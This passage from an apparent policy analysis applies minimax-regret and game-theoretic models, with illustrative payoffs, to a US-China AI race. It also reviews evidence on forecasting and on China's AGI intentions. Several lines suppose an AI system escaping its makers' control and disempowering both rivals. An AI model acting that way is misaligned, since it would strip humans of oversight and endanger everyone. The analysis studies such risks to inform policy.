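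### Dividing the effort

A government could also hedge by putting some of its effort into racing and the rest into slower, safer development. Manski's *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory* (2022) shows that when there are two undominated options and they can be mixed, the minimax-regret choice is always a mixture.

Suppose that payoffs are linear in the division, so that a 60-40 split yields 60 per cent of restraint's payoff plus 40 per cent of racing's. The split's payoff is 32.8 against a racer and 62.8 against a restrained rival, in each case 7.2 below the best possible against that rival. No other division has a lower maximum regret. The share going to restraint is 1 − r/c, which equals the break-even probability.

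On these figures, the split beats both pure strategies and needs no monitors, but it loses to conditional restraint. To beat the split, conditional restraint needs much more accurate monitors than it needs to beat the pure strategies. They must miss fewer than about 22 per cent of racers and raise false alarms against fewer than about 21 per cent of restrained rivals.

But linear payoffs are hard to reconcile with the RAND model, where both countries bear all of c as soon as either one races. If a 40 per cent racing effort is enough to trigger all of c, the split yields only 44.8 against a restrained rival (70, plus 4.8 for the better odds, minus 30). Its largest regret is then 25.2, which is worse than racing outright. The case for the split therefore depends on whether the danger grows with the amount of racing or arrives in full with the first reckless project. One project could be enough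 if the danger is a system that escapes its makers' control.

### The assumptions that matter most

In the RAND model, both countries bear the shared cost if either races, even when the slower and more careful one wins. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, assume instead that the danger depends on how safely the winner worked. In their paper, which concerns superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability), a country that pauses has some chance of winning with a safe system even against a rival that races.

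With this assumption in the illustrative table and c back at 30, a country that holds back against a racer still wins 30 per cent of the time, and when it wins nobody bears the 30 points of danger. Its average share of the danger falls to 21, which raises its payoff from 28 to 37. The payoff from racing against a restrained rival is now 61. The largest regrets both fall by xc, to 3 for restraint and 9 for racing, so the threshold remains c = 2r. The result for maximin no longer holds, because once c exceeds r/x, which is 40 here, restraint has a higher payoff than racing against both types of rival and every sensible rule selects it.

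Under the formulas in Roussel and colleagues' paper, the best choice depends heavily on how bad the catastrophe would be. Roussel and colleagues assume a 15 per cent chance of disaster if the winner raced and none if it paused. For evenly matched countries in a winner-takes-all contest with moderate technological uncertainty, mutual restraint becomes stable when the harm from a disaster is about 0.8 times the value of a safe win. Above about 2.2 times, pausing is the better choice even against a racer. If the uncertainty halves, a small lead matters more, and the thresholds rise to about 1.6 and 8.9.

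Abraham and colleagues point to other assumptions that could fail. A second racer may add to the danger, and if it added more than 12 points, restraint would beat racing against both types. If coming second were better than coming first, because the follower could learn from the leader's mistakes, r would be negative and restraint would again beat racing against both types. If speed did not affect risk, c would be zero and racing would be better against both.

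The model also assumes the countries are equal, and people disagree about how equality affects a race. Roussel and colleagues find the temptation to cut corners strongest when the two sides are level, because a small burst of speed can then decide who wins. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race*, argue that level countries have the least reason to race. They say each further step ahead is worth more than the one before, so the first steps away from a tie are worth little, and the rival can cancel them by spending more too. The disagreement depends on whether a narrow win takes the whole prize. If it does, Roussel and colleagues are right about the temptation.

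Goldstein and Salib also compare racing with their proposal for a joint US-Chinese laboratory, which would give both countries the most powerful systems at about the same time. The RAND model has no equivalent, because even mutual restraint ends with one winner and one loser, and its payoff of 70 is the average of 100 for winning and 40 for losing. A government that dreads coming second would prefer a guaranteed 70 to that gamble.

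Averages also don't show how losses are distributed. A shared expected loss of 30 could be a certain loss of 30 or a 3 per cent chance of losing 1,000, and a risk-averse government would treat the second as worse. Risk aversion therefore strengthens the case for restraint against a restrained rival, but does little to strengthen it against a racer, because the country then faces the danger whichever strategy it chooses.

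The table includes only two types of rival and leaves out the conditional cooperator. Adding that type can change which strategy has the smallest maximum regret.

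## How the list of rival types and options changes the answer

Suppose a conditional cooperator replaces the restrained rival in the regret table. Racing no longer gives the country a head start, because the rival speeds up too. The country gets M − c if it races, just as it would against a committed racer, and still gets M if it shows restraint. Racing therefore lowers its payoff by c, the whole of the shared danger, instead of by c − r as it did against the restrained rival.

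The table shows the result with c at 20 and the other invented numbers as before (M is 70 and r is 12).

| | Committed racer | Conditional cooperator | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Racing** | 50 (regret 0) | 50 (regret 20) | 20 |
| **Restraint** | 38 (regret 12) | 70 (regret 0) | 12 |

With a restrained rival in the second column and the same danger, minimax regret favoured racing, which had a maximum regret of 8, compared with 12 for restraint. With a conditional cooperator there instead, it favours restraint, as it does whenever c is larger than r. Before, c had to exceed 2r. Keeping the restrained rival as a third column would not change the result, because racing's regret of 8 there is smaller than its regret of 20 against the conditional cooperator.

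The new column also affects governments willing to use a probability. Racing now gains r if the rival is a committed racer and loses c if it is not, so the break-even probability is c/(c + r). With c at 30, that is about 71 per cent, up from 60, so the adviser who puts the chance of a committed racer at 70 per cent now narrowly favours restraint. Restraint can still be right when c is smaller than r, the case that used to be a prisoner's dilemma. If c is 8, a government should hold back when it thinks the chance of a committed racer is below 40 per cent.

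This assumes that the rival replies at once. If it notices late and the country that races first keeps a fraction f of the first-mover reward r, racing's largest regret is c − fr, and minimax regret favours restraint only if c exceeds (1 + f)r. With c at 20, minimax regret would favour racing again if the delay let that country keep more than two thirds of the reward.

### The secret cheater

Some rivals might promise restraint and race in secret. Racing and plain restraint each have the same payoff against a secret racer as against an open one, but the payoff from conditional restraint depends on whether monitors catch the secret racer. With c back at 30, conditional restraint's regret is again 5 if they do and 15 if they don't, so its average regret is lower than plain restraint's as long as monitors miss fewer than 70 per cent of cheaters.

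But that share is a probability, and minimax regret is meant to work without probabilities. A strict user of the rule might instead list "cheater we catch" and "cheater we never catch" as separate states. The 15 then counts in full, however rare the perfect cheater is. Plain restraint now has the smallest maximum regret, at 12, so a government that fears undetectable cheating would give up its monitors. Few governments would, or should, follow that advice. Monitors are wasted on the perfect cheater, but the rule gives no weight to the clumsier cheaters they would catch.

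### An option that nobody chooses

The list of options also matters. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe a regime they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which rivals sabotage any state that makes an aggressive bid to dominate AI. Suppose a government adds a preventive strike on the rival's AI programme to its list. A strike might slow a racer and remove some of the danger, but against a restrained rival it would start a needless conflict. Suppose the strike yields 50 and 30 (again, invented numbers), with c at 30.

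| | Committed racer | Restrained rival | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Racing** | 40 (regret 10) | 52 (regret 18) | 18 |
| **Restraint** | 28 (regret 22) | 70 (regret 0) | 22 |
| **Preventive strike** | 50 (regret 0) | 30 (regret 40) | 40 |

Without the strike option, restraint has a maximum regret of 12 and racing has 18, so a country minimizing its maximum regret would choose restraint. Adding the strike raises restraint's maximum regret to 22 and leaves racing's at 18, so the country would race instead, even though the strike itself ranks last. Decision theorists call this reversal menu dependence. It violates Milnor's row adjunction condition.

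Minimax regret selects restraint if the government compares it only with racing, or only with the strike. Yet it does not select restraint when the government considers all three options together.

A defender of the rule can repeat that regret should change when the best possible result changes. Holding back against a racer used to forgo at most 12 points. It now forgoes 22, and racing would have recovered more than half of that loss.

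This is a problem because racing is still 12 points better than restraint against a racer and 18 points worse against a restrained rival. Suppose two governments have identical payoffs, but one is forbidden by its constitution to strike first, while the other is free to do so but certain that it never would. Under minimax regret, the first holds back and the second races. It is hard to see how the second government could justify racing to its citizens when the only difference is an option it would never use.

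Worse, the reversal would still occur if the strike's payoff against a restrained rival were minus 1,000 instead of 30. Adding any option that yields more than 46 against a racer switches the choice to racing, however low that option's payoff against a restrained rival. An adviser who wants to race therefore has a reason to put a strike on the list, and an adviser who wants restraint can also add an option that changes the answer. With c at 20, minimax regret favours racing, but adding a treaty that yields 80 with a restrained rival and 20 against a racer switches the choice to restraint, even though the treaty, like the strike, is not itself chosen.

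People dispute whether a strike would be worth more than 46. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, considers the case in which China tries to stop an American bid for superintelligence. AI chips are concentrated in relatively few places, which makes them fairly easy to sabotage, but the United States could move its work into hardened underground data centres or spread it over many sites. Delaney roughly estimates a 25 per cent chance that such threats or attacks would delay AI by at least six months. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by a RAND analyst, argues that the basic threat is not credible because neither country could carry it out without nuclear weapons. If so, the strike should be removed from the list of options, and the advice to race no longer holds.

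After the addition, conditional restraint's largest regret rises from 5 to 15 when monitoring works, which is still below racing's 18. But it now stays ahead of racing only if its monitors miss fewer than 30 per cent of racers.

Other additions leave the regrets of the existing options unchanged. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and prepare to counter an adversary's AI-enabled forces, whatever the pace of development. Suppose that adding these preparations to restraint gains 8 points against a racer and loses 8 against a restrained rival, for payoffs of 36 and 62. In the table without a strike, the new option's largest regret is 8, which is lower than that of either restraint or racing. The other options' regrets stay the same because the new option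 is not the best against either type of rival.

### Extinction and subjugation

People who argue about AI races often have far worse losses in mind than 12 or 30 points. Some fear that a race will end in human extinction, which would make c larger in the model. Others fear that a rival who wins will subjugate everyone else for good, which would make r larger by widening the gap between coming first and coming second. Multiplying every payoff by a million changes none of the choices, so they depend on the ratio of c to r rather than on the absolute size of either loss.

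A little arithmetic shows what the ratio demands. In the example, racing raises a country's chance of coming first by 20 percentage points. Let s be the chance that coming second ends in subjugation, and q the chance of extinction that a race adds. If the two outcomes are equally bad and dwarf everything else, r is 0.2s and c is q, measured in units of that loss. Against the original two rival types, minimax regret then favours restraint if

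q > 0.4s.

If coming second meant certain subjugation, restraint would be the choice only if racing added more than 40 percentage points of extinction risk. If subjugation followed only one time in ten, that threshold would fall to 4 points. Both thresholds are a tenth as high for someone who thinks extinction is ten times as bad as subjugation, and replacing the restrained rival with a conditional cooperator halves them.

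Those who fear subjugation most therefore need s to be high. Delaney collects their arguments. Once AI automates AI research, a small lead could quickly grow into a decisive economic and military advantage. The leader might promise not to abuse it, but the usual international pressures would no longer bind a country that nobody could resist. Fearon's doubts about disarming a nuclear power weigh against a high s, as does the chance that the follower stays close by copying or stealing the leader's models. Delaney adds that a country able to overthrow a rival government might still decide it wasn't worth the trouble.

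Those who fear extinction need q to be high. They can add that an AI system beyond anyone's control would disempower the winner along with the loser. Some people in the industry now share this worry. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) recount in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* that Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, called in September 2026 for slowing development so that safety research could catch up. The heads of several competing companies voiced support. Critics replied that government intervention might mainly protect the companies already in front. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps argues that a faster race would shorten the most dangerous period, which amounts to claiming that c is small.

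The rule assigns no probability to the rival's type, but both calculations use the probabilities x, q and s to fill in the table. Someone who distrusted these too could treat every outcome as a separate state, such as "racing proves fatal" or "the slower country loses and is subjugated". Racing's largest regret would then be the whole loss from extinction, and restraint's would be the whole loss from subjugation, however unlikely each was. That is a poor way to choose, because a disaster that is merely conceivable could outweigh one that is probable.

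### A rival that thinks

Minimax regret treats the rival like the weather in the farmer's problem, but the rival is also making a decision, perhaps with a similar table whose columns are this country's possible types.

One fix is to model both sides as minimising regret. In Hyafil and Boutilier's *Regret Minimizing Equilibria and Mechanisms for Games with Strict Type Uncertainty*, each player knows its own type and which types the other might be, but has no probabilities for them. A strategy specifies what each type would do. Given the other player's strategy, each player chooses the strategy that minimises its largest regret across the other's possible types. When both do this, they are in a minimax-regret equilibrium.

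Suppose a government is either worried (c = 30) or unworried (c = 5), and r is 12 for both. An unworried government always races. If worried governments expect each other to hold back, each faces the original regret table, with the unworried rival as the committed racer and the worried one as the restrained rival. Restraint has the smaller maximum regret, so they hold back, as expected. If worried governments instead expect each other to race, racing carries no regret, so they race, again as expected.

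Hyafil and Boutilier prove that an equilibrium always exists when players can randomise. In this example, a worried government that expects worried rivals to hold back would itself hold back with a probability of only 60 per cent. A worried rival, anticipating this, would cut its own probability of holding back to 33 per cent, which makes racing the better choice against both types. The only equilibrium is therefore for everyone to race, unless c is at least four times r. Robust games, a related approach in which each player maximises its worst payoff, also lead to racing, however large c is, for the same reason that maximin does.

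In Halpern and Pass's *Iterated Regret Minimization*, each player starts with no expectations about the other and eliminates every strategy that does not minimise maximum regret. Each then assumes the other has done the same and repeats the calculation with the remaining strategies. In a prisoner's dilemma, only racing survives. In a symmetric coordination game with two strategies, the surviving equilibrium is the one where a player loses more by deviating alone. That loss is c − r from mutual restraint and r from mutual racing, so restraint survives only if c exceeds 2r, the same threshold as before. The two governments that race when c is 20 therefore still race, even after each considers how the other reasons.

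Repeating the game doesn't lead them to cooperate either. Halpern and Pass prove that players who follow their procedure defect in every round of a repeated prisoner's dilemma, even an endless one, because cooperating before the other player has done so always increases the largest regret. The players can cooperate if they start with a narrower list of strategies that they think the other might use, so the answer again depends on the list.

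Equilibrium models don't use a list of rival types; they derive the rival's behaviour from its interests. In the single-round game that opens Root's paper, sabotage is the dominant choice even though mutual cooperation would give the highest economic growth. Root then adds "wonder weapons" that an AGI breakthrough might produce, repeated play, and the possibility of preemptive strikes. Each of these additions intensifies the competition. Cooperation to stop the technology spreading becomes possible only in the last step, when shared risks accumulate.

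Repetition makes matters worse for Root, which is surprising because the threat of retaliation usually helps. Abraham and colleagues study a "grim trigger", under which both countries hold back until one races, and then both race for good. In the earlier example with AGI arriving in one round in ten, mutual restraint broke down if a lone racer gained more than 2 points a round from ordinary AI. Under a grim trigger, restraint can hold until that gain exceeds 32 points a round, assuming that mutual racing and mutual restraint bring equal gains in the meantime. A country that follows this strategy is a conditional cooperator, so a calculating rival may well choose to be one. But the threat works only if each country can detect the other's racing.

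Fudenberg and Koh examine both the threat and the detection. They model two companies, though they think their results might also apply to the United States and China. Each company can change its speed at any moment. Safety research advances at a constant fraction g of full speed, and when the more capable company gets ahead of safety research, both face a risk of a disaster that ends all profits. A company's own progress raises its profits at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at rate β.

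The outcome depends on the hazard, the rate at which racing leads to disaster. Below (1 − g)(α − β), companies that start level with safety cannot sustain a permanent agreement to keep pace with it. Above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and all-out racing is not. Between the two thresholds, both are equilibria. If α is 2, β is 1 and g is one half, the thresholds are 0.5 and 1. Faster safety research lowers both thresholds.

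The regret table has no equivalent of the high-hazard region in Fudenberg and Koh's model. In the table, a country that slows down against a racer escapes none of the danger, so racing is always the best reply to racing. In the model, the danger depends on whoever is ahead, so a leader that slows down makes both sides safer until the follower catches up. This seems more realistic when one side has a clear lead. Between the model's thresholds, however, a government still has to judge which type of rival it faces.

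Fudenberg and Koh also let each company hide its progress for a fixed time, which brings back the secret cheater. A cheater who races unseen for a time L gains a lead of (1 − g)L before the other company can respond. Pacing fails at low hazards however short the delay, and survives any delay at high hazards. At hazards in between, it survives delays up to a limit that rises steeply with the hazard. With the values above, a discount rate of 3 and a constant hazard, raising the hazard from 0.6 to 0.9 makes this limit about seven times as long. Outside evaluators who report on models before release would shorten the actual delay, and so make pacing possible at hazards where secrecy would otherwise prevent it.

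## Are a rival's AI intentions deeply uncertain or only hard to estimate?

A government with a trustworthy probability that its rival is a committed racer would have little use for minimax regret, because it could compare that probability with the break-even point and choose a strategy. Economists have argued for a century about whether probabilities for one-off events mean anything, and over the past two decades psychologists and political scientists have tested whether people can estimate them well.

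### The case for deep uncertainty

In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, Knight (1921) sorted probabilities by where they come from. The chance of rolling a six follows from the shape of the die, and the chance that a house burns down comes from counting fires among similar houses. A manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge a factory must rely on judgement, because the circumstances are too unusual to offer comparable cases to count. Knight kept the word "uncertainty" for cases like the manufacturer's, and a government judging a rival's AI programme is in much the same position.

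Knight held, though, that the difference was one of degree, since nothing is wholly unique, and that business people in the manufacturer's position do form a probability and act on it. He added that one can check a person's judgement by looking at how often their past decisions of all kinds turned out well, instead of looking for similar factories. Modern research on forecasting works in roughly this way.

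Daniel Ellsberg's *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961) gave a reason to think that people treat unknown odds differently from known ones. *How Much Ambiguity Aversion*, by Binmore, Stewart and Voorhoeve, describes a version of his example in which an urn holds ten red balls and twenty that are black or white in an unknown proportion. Given a choice between winning $100 if a ball drawn from the urn is red and winning $100 if it is black, many people bet on red, which they know has a one in three chance. Given a choice between "red or white" and "black or white", many of the same people bet on "black or white", which they know has a two in three chance.

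No probability for black fits both choices. Preferring red to black implies that black has a chance below one third. Preferring "black or white" to "red or white" implies that black is more likely than red, so its chance is above one third. The choices also break one of Savage's axioms, because the second pair of bets differs from the first only in that white now wins either way. Ellsberg thought people who chose like this were reasonable. They acted as if bad outcomes were somewhat more likely than in their own best estimates, though they did not expect the worst.

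The urn example shows that many people dislike unknown odds, but that alone doesn't justify acting on the dislike. Someone wary of betting on black could toss a fair coin to choose between black and white, which gives a one-in-three chance of winning whatever the mix of black and white balls.

The usual definition of deep uncertainty, from *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003), is less strict than Knight's. Disagreement over the probabilities is enough to meet it, so two advisers who are each sure of their own estimate can be deeply uncertain as a pair. Whether either estimate is accurate is a separate question that can be studied. Lempert (2025) is pessimistic about this, and argues in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration* that relying on predictions under such conditions can often undermine trust and lead to worse decisions.

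### What is special about a rival's intentions

There are no earlier AGI races to count, so an analyst can widen the reference class to include contests over nuclear weapons or spaceflight, but the estimate then depends on which contests seem similar enough. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) cite the view that every event is unique in some way, so someone always has to choose the class.

A rival's intentions may also not exist yet. If its leaders have never seriously considered how they would respond to the other side slowing down, there is no plan for spies to find. An analyst can still estimate what those leaders are likely to decide, just as people estimate the verdict of a jury that has not yet met.

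Deception weakens the evidence about a rival's intentions. A government committed to racing gains by sounding restrained, and one that would gladly slow down may sound determined in order to get a better bargain. The number of people involved also weakens the evidence, since the estimate has to cover ministries, local governments and competing companies. These are reasons to keep the probability estimate away from 0 and 1, but they don't make it meaningless.

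A more serious obstacle is that the rival's behaviour depends on the government's. A type is a rule for responding, so the government has to estimate the probability of a rule when events only ever reveal part of it. If both countries race, nobody finds out whether the rival would have held back if the government had. The outcome therefore can't be used to score a forecaster who put the chance of a committed racer at 20 per cent against one who put it at 70 per cent.

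### What forecasters have achieved

Before the Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff agreed that the plan to topple Fidel Castro had about a 30 per cent chance of working. They told President Kennedy in writing that it had "a fair chance of success", which he took to mean that the odds were good. Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018) use the story in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* to argue against vagueness in foreign policy. Jeffrey Friedman makes the wider case for explicit probabilities in his book *War and Chance* (2019).

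Critics reply that such numbers are falsely precise. The intelligence scholar Mark Lowenthal has asked how a six in ten chance differs from a seven in ten chance, apart from the analyst's conviction. If a government's break-even probability lay between the two, its decision to race would depend on that difference.

Friedman and colleagues tested whether the extra precision carries information. They used 888,328 forecasts by 1,832 people from a tournament that a US intelligence research agency sponsored between 2011 and 2015. The tournament had 380 yes-or-no questions, such as whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a certain date. The researchers scored each forecast with the Brier score, the squared gap between the probability and what happened. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always answers 50 per cent scores 0.25. The average score was 0.153.

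They then rounded the forecasts to coarser scales and scored them again. If forecasters' finer distinctions were only noise, rounding would do no harm.

| Scale after rounding | Average rise in error, all forecasters | Average rise in error, best forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Two categories (likely, unlikely) | 31% | 562% |
| Three categories (low, medium, high) | 12% | 236% |
| Seven equal categories | 2% | 40% |

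The best forecasters were the top 2 per cent in each year, whom the tournament's organisers called superforecasters. Their percentages are so large partly because their errors were small to begin with. For the group as a whole, seven categories preserved nearly all the accuracy, which supports Lowenthal's view of the last few percentage points. But a government facing the AI decision needs to know which side of the break-even point the probability falls on, so it does not need fine gradations everywhere on the scale.

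Professional analysts have done well too. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, checked 1,514 forecasts that a Canadian intelligence unit made between 2005 and 2011. One forecast gave a one in ten chance that either of two countries would decide to launch an offensive war within six months. The analysts were on the right side of 50 per cent in 94 per cent of cases. Their Brier score was 0.074, compared with 0.24 for someone who based every forecast only on how often the sampled events happened overall.

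The analysts' main fault was underconfidence, especially on harder and more important questions. When they said something was 75 per cent likely, it tended to happen more often than that. Mandel and Barnes found that moving the probabilities closer to 0 and 1 cut the average gap between the forecasts and how often the events happened from 12.7 percentage points to 4.2. In *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence* (2017), they found the same mixture of accuracy and underconfidence in 2,013 forecasts expressed in words such as "likely".

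These results are hard to reconcile with the view that political events are too singular for probabilities. But the forecasters' skill may not extend to a rival's AI intentions. The average tournament forecast came 76 days before its question closed, and the Canadian forecasts looked ahead about a year at most, while a government choosing an AI strategy may care about the next five or ten years. Tournament forecasters are also unusual. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) describes 743 of them as above average in intelligence and political knowledge, though intelligence analysts presumably are too.

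Researchers can also score only questions that have clear answers. The tournament's sponsors wrote every question so that a judge could settle it, and Mandel and Barnes left out the roughly 20 per cent of numerical forecasts whose outcomes were ambiguous. They would probably also have left out a forecast of whether China would slow down if the United States did.

Forecasts can sometimes be scored, but *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021) reports that most intelligence organisations do not keep track of their accuracy. A minister who is told there is a 40 per cent chance that a rival is committed to racing therefore usually cannot find out how often that office's past 40 per cent forecasts came true.

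### How governments read their adversaries

Good estimates also help little if leaders ignore them. The political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo, in *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2013), examined how Britain judged Nazi Germany's intentions in the 1930s, and how the Carter and second Reagan administrations judged the Soviet Union's. She used more than 30,000 archival documents and interviews with former officials.

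Leaders relied heavily on personal impressions. Neville Chamberlain trusted his own reading of Hitler over the doubts of cabinet colleagues, who pointed to Hitler's record of broken promises. He abandoned that reading only when Germany invaded Czechoslovakia in March 1939. Meetings with Mikhail Gorbachev helped make Ronald Reagan less suspicious of Soviet intentions. Reagan's defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, still believed the Soviet Union was expansionist even after Gorbachev had made concessions that required Soviet sacrifices.

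Intelligence agencies looked mostly at weapons, which they knew how to count. In April 1938 the British chiefs of staff estimated that Germany would not be ready for war before January 1942. American estimates of Soviet intentions could be circular, because analysts made assumptions about Soviet aims to project Soviet forces and then inferred Soviet aims from those projections.

Yarhi-Milo does not judge who read the adversary correctly, which would require knowing what its leaders intended. But both habits would be easy to repeat with AI. Trump and Xi each had the chance to form a vivid impression of the other when they discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026, and their agencies can count chips and data centres. An analyst who assumes that China wants AGI may interpret a new data centre as a step towards it, and later cite the data centre as proof of that assumption.

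An intelligence agency may also defer to a leader's impressions. President Carter had met Leonid Brezhnev, but his director of central intelligence, Stansfield Turner, had not. Turner recalled having to accept, when Carter and the agency disagreed about Brezhnev's plans, that Carter might understand Brezhnev better.

### Is China racing to AGI?

ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, staged a debate on this in early 2025 between an imagined believer and sceptic. Much of it concerned the wording of official texts. In spring 2023 the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership, called for the development of *tongyong rengong zhineng*, which can mean either AGI or "general-purpose AI". A couple of months later, an article in the party newspaper *People's Daily* explained the term in the second, more modest sense. The industry ministry then listed AGI as a funding priority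 alongside the metaverse, for projects aiming for data centres of only 1,024 chips.

Other signals suggest greater ambition. In February 2025 Gao Wen, a laboratory director who once briefed Xi on AI, described AI in *People's Daily* as a commanding height in the competition between great powers. But Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang said that China would not join in unrestrained international competition. The believer in ChinaTalk's debate dismisses Ding's statement as diplomacy, and a government committed to racing would want Washington to hear it.

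The heads of China's AI companies disagree about AGI. Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek has said "Our destination is AGI", and Eddie Wu of Alibaba has called AGI the company's ultimate goal. Robin Li of Baidu thinks today's systems are far from AGI and that nobody yet knows how to build it.

The sceptic has a stronger case on spending. Alibaba promised about $52 billion over three years for cloud and AI hardware, or $17.5 billion a year, compared with the $77.8 billion Amazon spent in 2024. The Bank of China announced about $140 billion over five years, but that covers robotics, biomanufacturing and new materials as well as computing. In 2026 the four largest American cloud companies announced $650 billion in AI spending for the year, according to Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*.

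Brookings finds that Chinese companies, with exceptions such as Liang's and Wu's, talk less about AGI than American ones and compete mainly on efficiency, adoption and physical products such as cars and robots. Government policy has similar priorities. The "AI Plus" initiative promotes the use of AI in manufacturing, education and health care, and the latest five-year plan makes robots and other machines with built-in AI a target industry. The Wire China's *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence* (2025) likewise argues that China puts long-term development first.

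Beijing has limited its own laboratories' access to chips. According to Alvin Graylin's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* (2026), the Chinese government made companies seek approval to buy Nvidia's H200 after Washington allowed its sale, and the US commerce secretary's remarks suggested that none had been sold. A country sprinting towards AGI would probably not turn away good chips. However, Brookings explains the limits as protection for China's own chip industry, and a government that was preparing for a long race and could not rely on its supplier might also impose them.

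ChinaTalk judged that the sceptic made the stronger case, especially about the government, and the evidence from 2026 mostly supports that judgement. But nearly all of that evidence concerns what China is doing now, and a rival's type also includes what it would do if AGI looked close or if it had enough chips. Graylin, who is sceptical of the race story, estimates that the gap between the best American and Chinese models has shrunk from 12–14 months to two or three. A rival that close might find racing more tempting. He also describes the Chinese industry as many competing firms rather than a single actor, but concedes that the state can direct them when it sees critical interests at stake.

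How much China's behaviour reveals about its intentions depends on the reason for it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a government starts at even odds that China is a committed racer. It observes small computing clusters, a focus on efficiency and a focus on applications, and thinks each is twice as likely if China is not one. If the three observations are independent, the odds halve three times and the probability drops to 11 per cent. But a shortage of chips could produce all three. If they amount to a single piece of evidence, the probability drops only to 33 per cent, and if a committed racer without chips would look exactly like a country that is not racing, it stays at 50 per cent.

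Some parts of the question are easier to forecast. ChinaTalk said it would reconsider if the government or major investors began radically centralising resources and changed their public tone. Forecasters could estimate the probability that Beijing will set up a single national AGI project by a given date, and a judge could later score their forecasts. The forecasts would still leave open whether Beijing would drop such a project if Washington dropped its own.

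### When a range is enough

A government that cannot defend a single probability that its rival is a committed racer may still be able to defend a range. Someone who takes China's focus on applications at face value might put the chance that China is a committed racer between 0.1 and 0.4. Someone who suspects that the chip shortage caused this focus might put it between 0.3 and 0.8. Both ranges are only illustrative.

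In the original regret table, with c at 30, racing has a higher expected payoff than restraint only if that chance is above 0.6. The range from 0.1 to 0.4 is entirely below 0.6, so the advisers can rule out racing without agreeing on where in the range the true chance lies. The range from 0.3 to 0.8 includes 0.6, so it does not settle the choice. The table gives the expected payoffs at the ends of both ranges, using the same invented numbers as before and assuming for now that monitors never make mistakes.

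| Chance of a committed racer | Racing | Restraint | Conditional restraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 50.8 | 65.8 | 63.8 |
| 0.4 | 47.2 | 53.2 | 54.2 |
| 0.3 | 48.4 | 57.4 | 57.4 |
| 0.8 | 42.4 | 36.4 | 41.4 |

Between 0.1 and 0.4, restraint beats racing by at least 6 points. Whether restraint or conditional restraint does better depends on which side of 0.3 the value falls, but the difference is small. Within this range, restraint trails by at most 1 point and conditional restraint by at most 2.

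Restraint leads racing by 9 points at a probability of 0.3, the bottom of the range, and trails it by 6 at 0.8, the top. If these are the only two options, the government needs a further rule, and different rules give different answers. Minimising the largest expected regret selects restraint, because its largest expected regret is 6 points and racing's is 9. A government with a strong form of the caution that Ellsberg described would judge each option by the worst probability in the range. That is 0.8 for both, so it would race, because racing leads there.

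The choice also depends heavily on the ends of the range, so an adviser can change it by claiming to be less sure. With two options, minimising the largest expected regret gives the same choice as using the midpoint, which is 0.55 here. If one adviser insists on raising the top of the range to 0.95, the midpoint rises to 0.625 and the rule selects racing.

Conditional restraint avoids most of this trouble because it is never more than 1 point behind the best option across the range from 0.3 to 0.8. Even if monitors missed one racer in five and falsely accused one restrained rival in ten, conditional restraint would never be more than about 3 points behind. A government with good enough monitors would therefore lose little by leaving the argument about intentions unresolved.

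This analysis treats the break-even point as known, but it depends on the size of the shared danger. If c were 16 instead of 30, the break-even point would be 0.25, and even the range from 0.1 to 0.4 would no longer rule out racing. If c were above 60, the break-even point would be above 0.8, and restraint would beat racing throughout both ranges. Better evidence about the danger could settle the choice between racing and restraint even if the rival's intentions remained just as unclear.

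## How RAND learned to plan without forecasts

RAND developed much of the practical method for planning around an unpredictable rival through its work for the US military. In the early 1980s, RAND analysts were using computer simulations of combat to advise on weapons and strategy. Their colleagues disagreed about how useful the results were, since nobody could check most simulated wars against real ones.

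In April 1982 Argentine forces landed on the Falkland Islands, and a British task force set sail a few days later. Everyone knew which forces would fight, and the long voyage left about two months for analysis. The sceptics at RAND challenged the modellers to predict the war. The modellers declined, saying their simulations were for insight, not prediction. The sceptics wondered what use insight was from a model whose predictions nobody trusted.

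Prediction was probably the wrong test of a model, although the critics who applied it had a point. In the Falklands War, the British needed to know which ships and aircraft to bring and how to use them. Argentina's anti-ship missiles were unexpectedly effective, and a model of how the fleet would fare if they worked could have helped, even without an estimate of how likely that was.

### Models that nobody can check

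In the RAND paper *Exploratory Modeling and the Use of Simulation for Policy Analysis*, Bankes (1992) explained why combat models had serious problems that other large simulations did not. Digital wind tunnels and simulations of nuclear explosions work well because engineers can compare their results with experiments. No comparable experiments are possible for a model of World War III. Analysts can test parts of a combat model, but the whole model remains uncertain, and a small error in an input may produce a large error in the outcome.

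Modellers often respond to uncertainty by adding detail. Bankes mocks this habit with a story in which the Joint Chiefs of Staff order a combat model that leaves nothing out. The model has several million lines of code and hundreds of thousands of inputs, so its operators can run only a few cases. Its graphics impress the sponsors, and its managers are promoted. Then someone finds that a small change to one input greatly changes the result. After many revisions, the staff abandon the model and immediately start work on its successor.

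In *Exploratory Modeling for Policy Analysis* (1993), Bankes separated two uses of models. A consolidative model combines what people know about a system and can stand in for that system once it has passed enough tests. An exploratory model only shows what follows from a set of assumptions, and the analyst runs it many times with different ones. Varying the assumptions is the main work of exploratory modelling, whereas in ordinary modelling people do it as a check at the end, if they have time.

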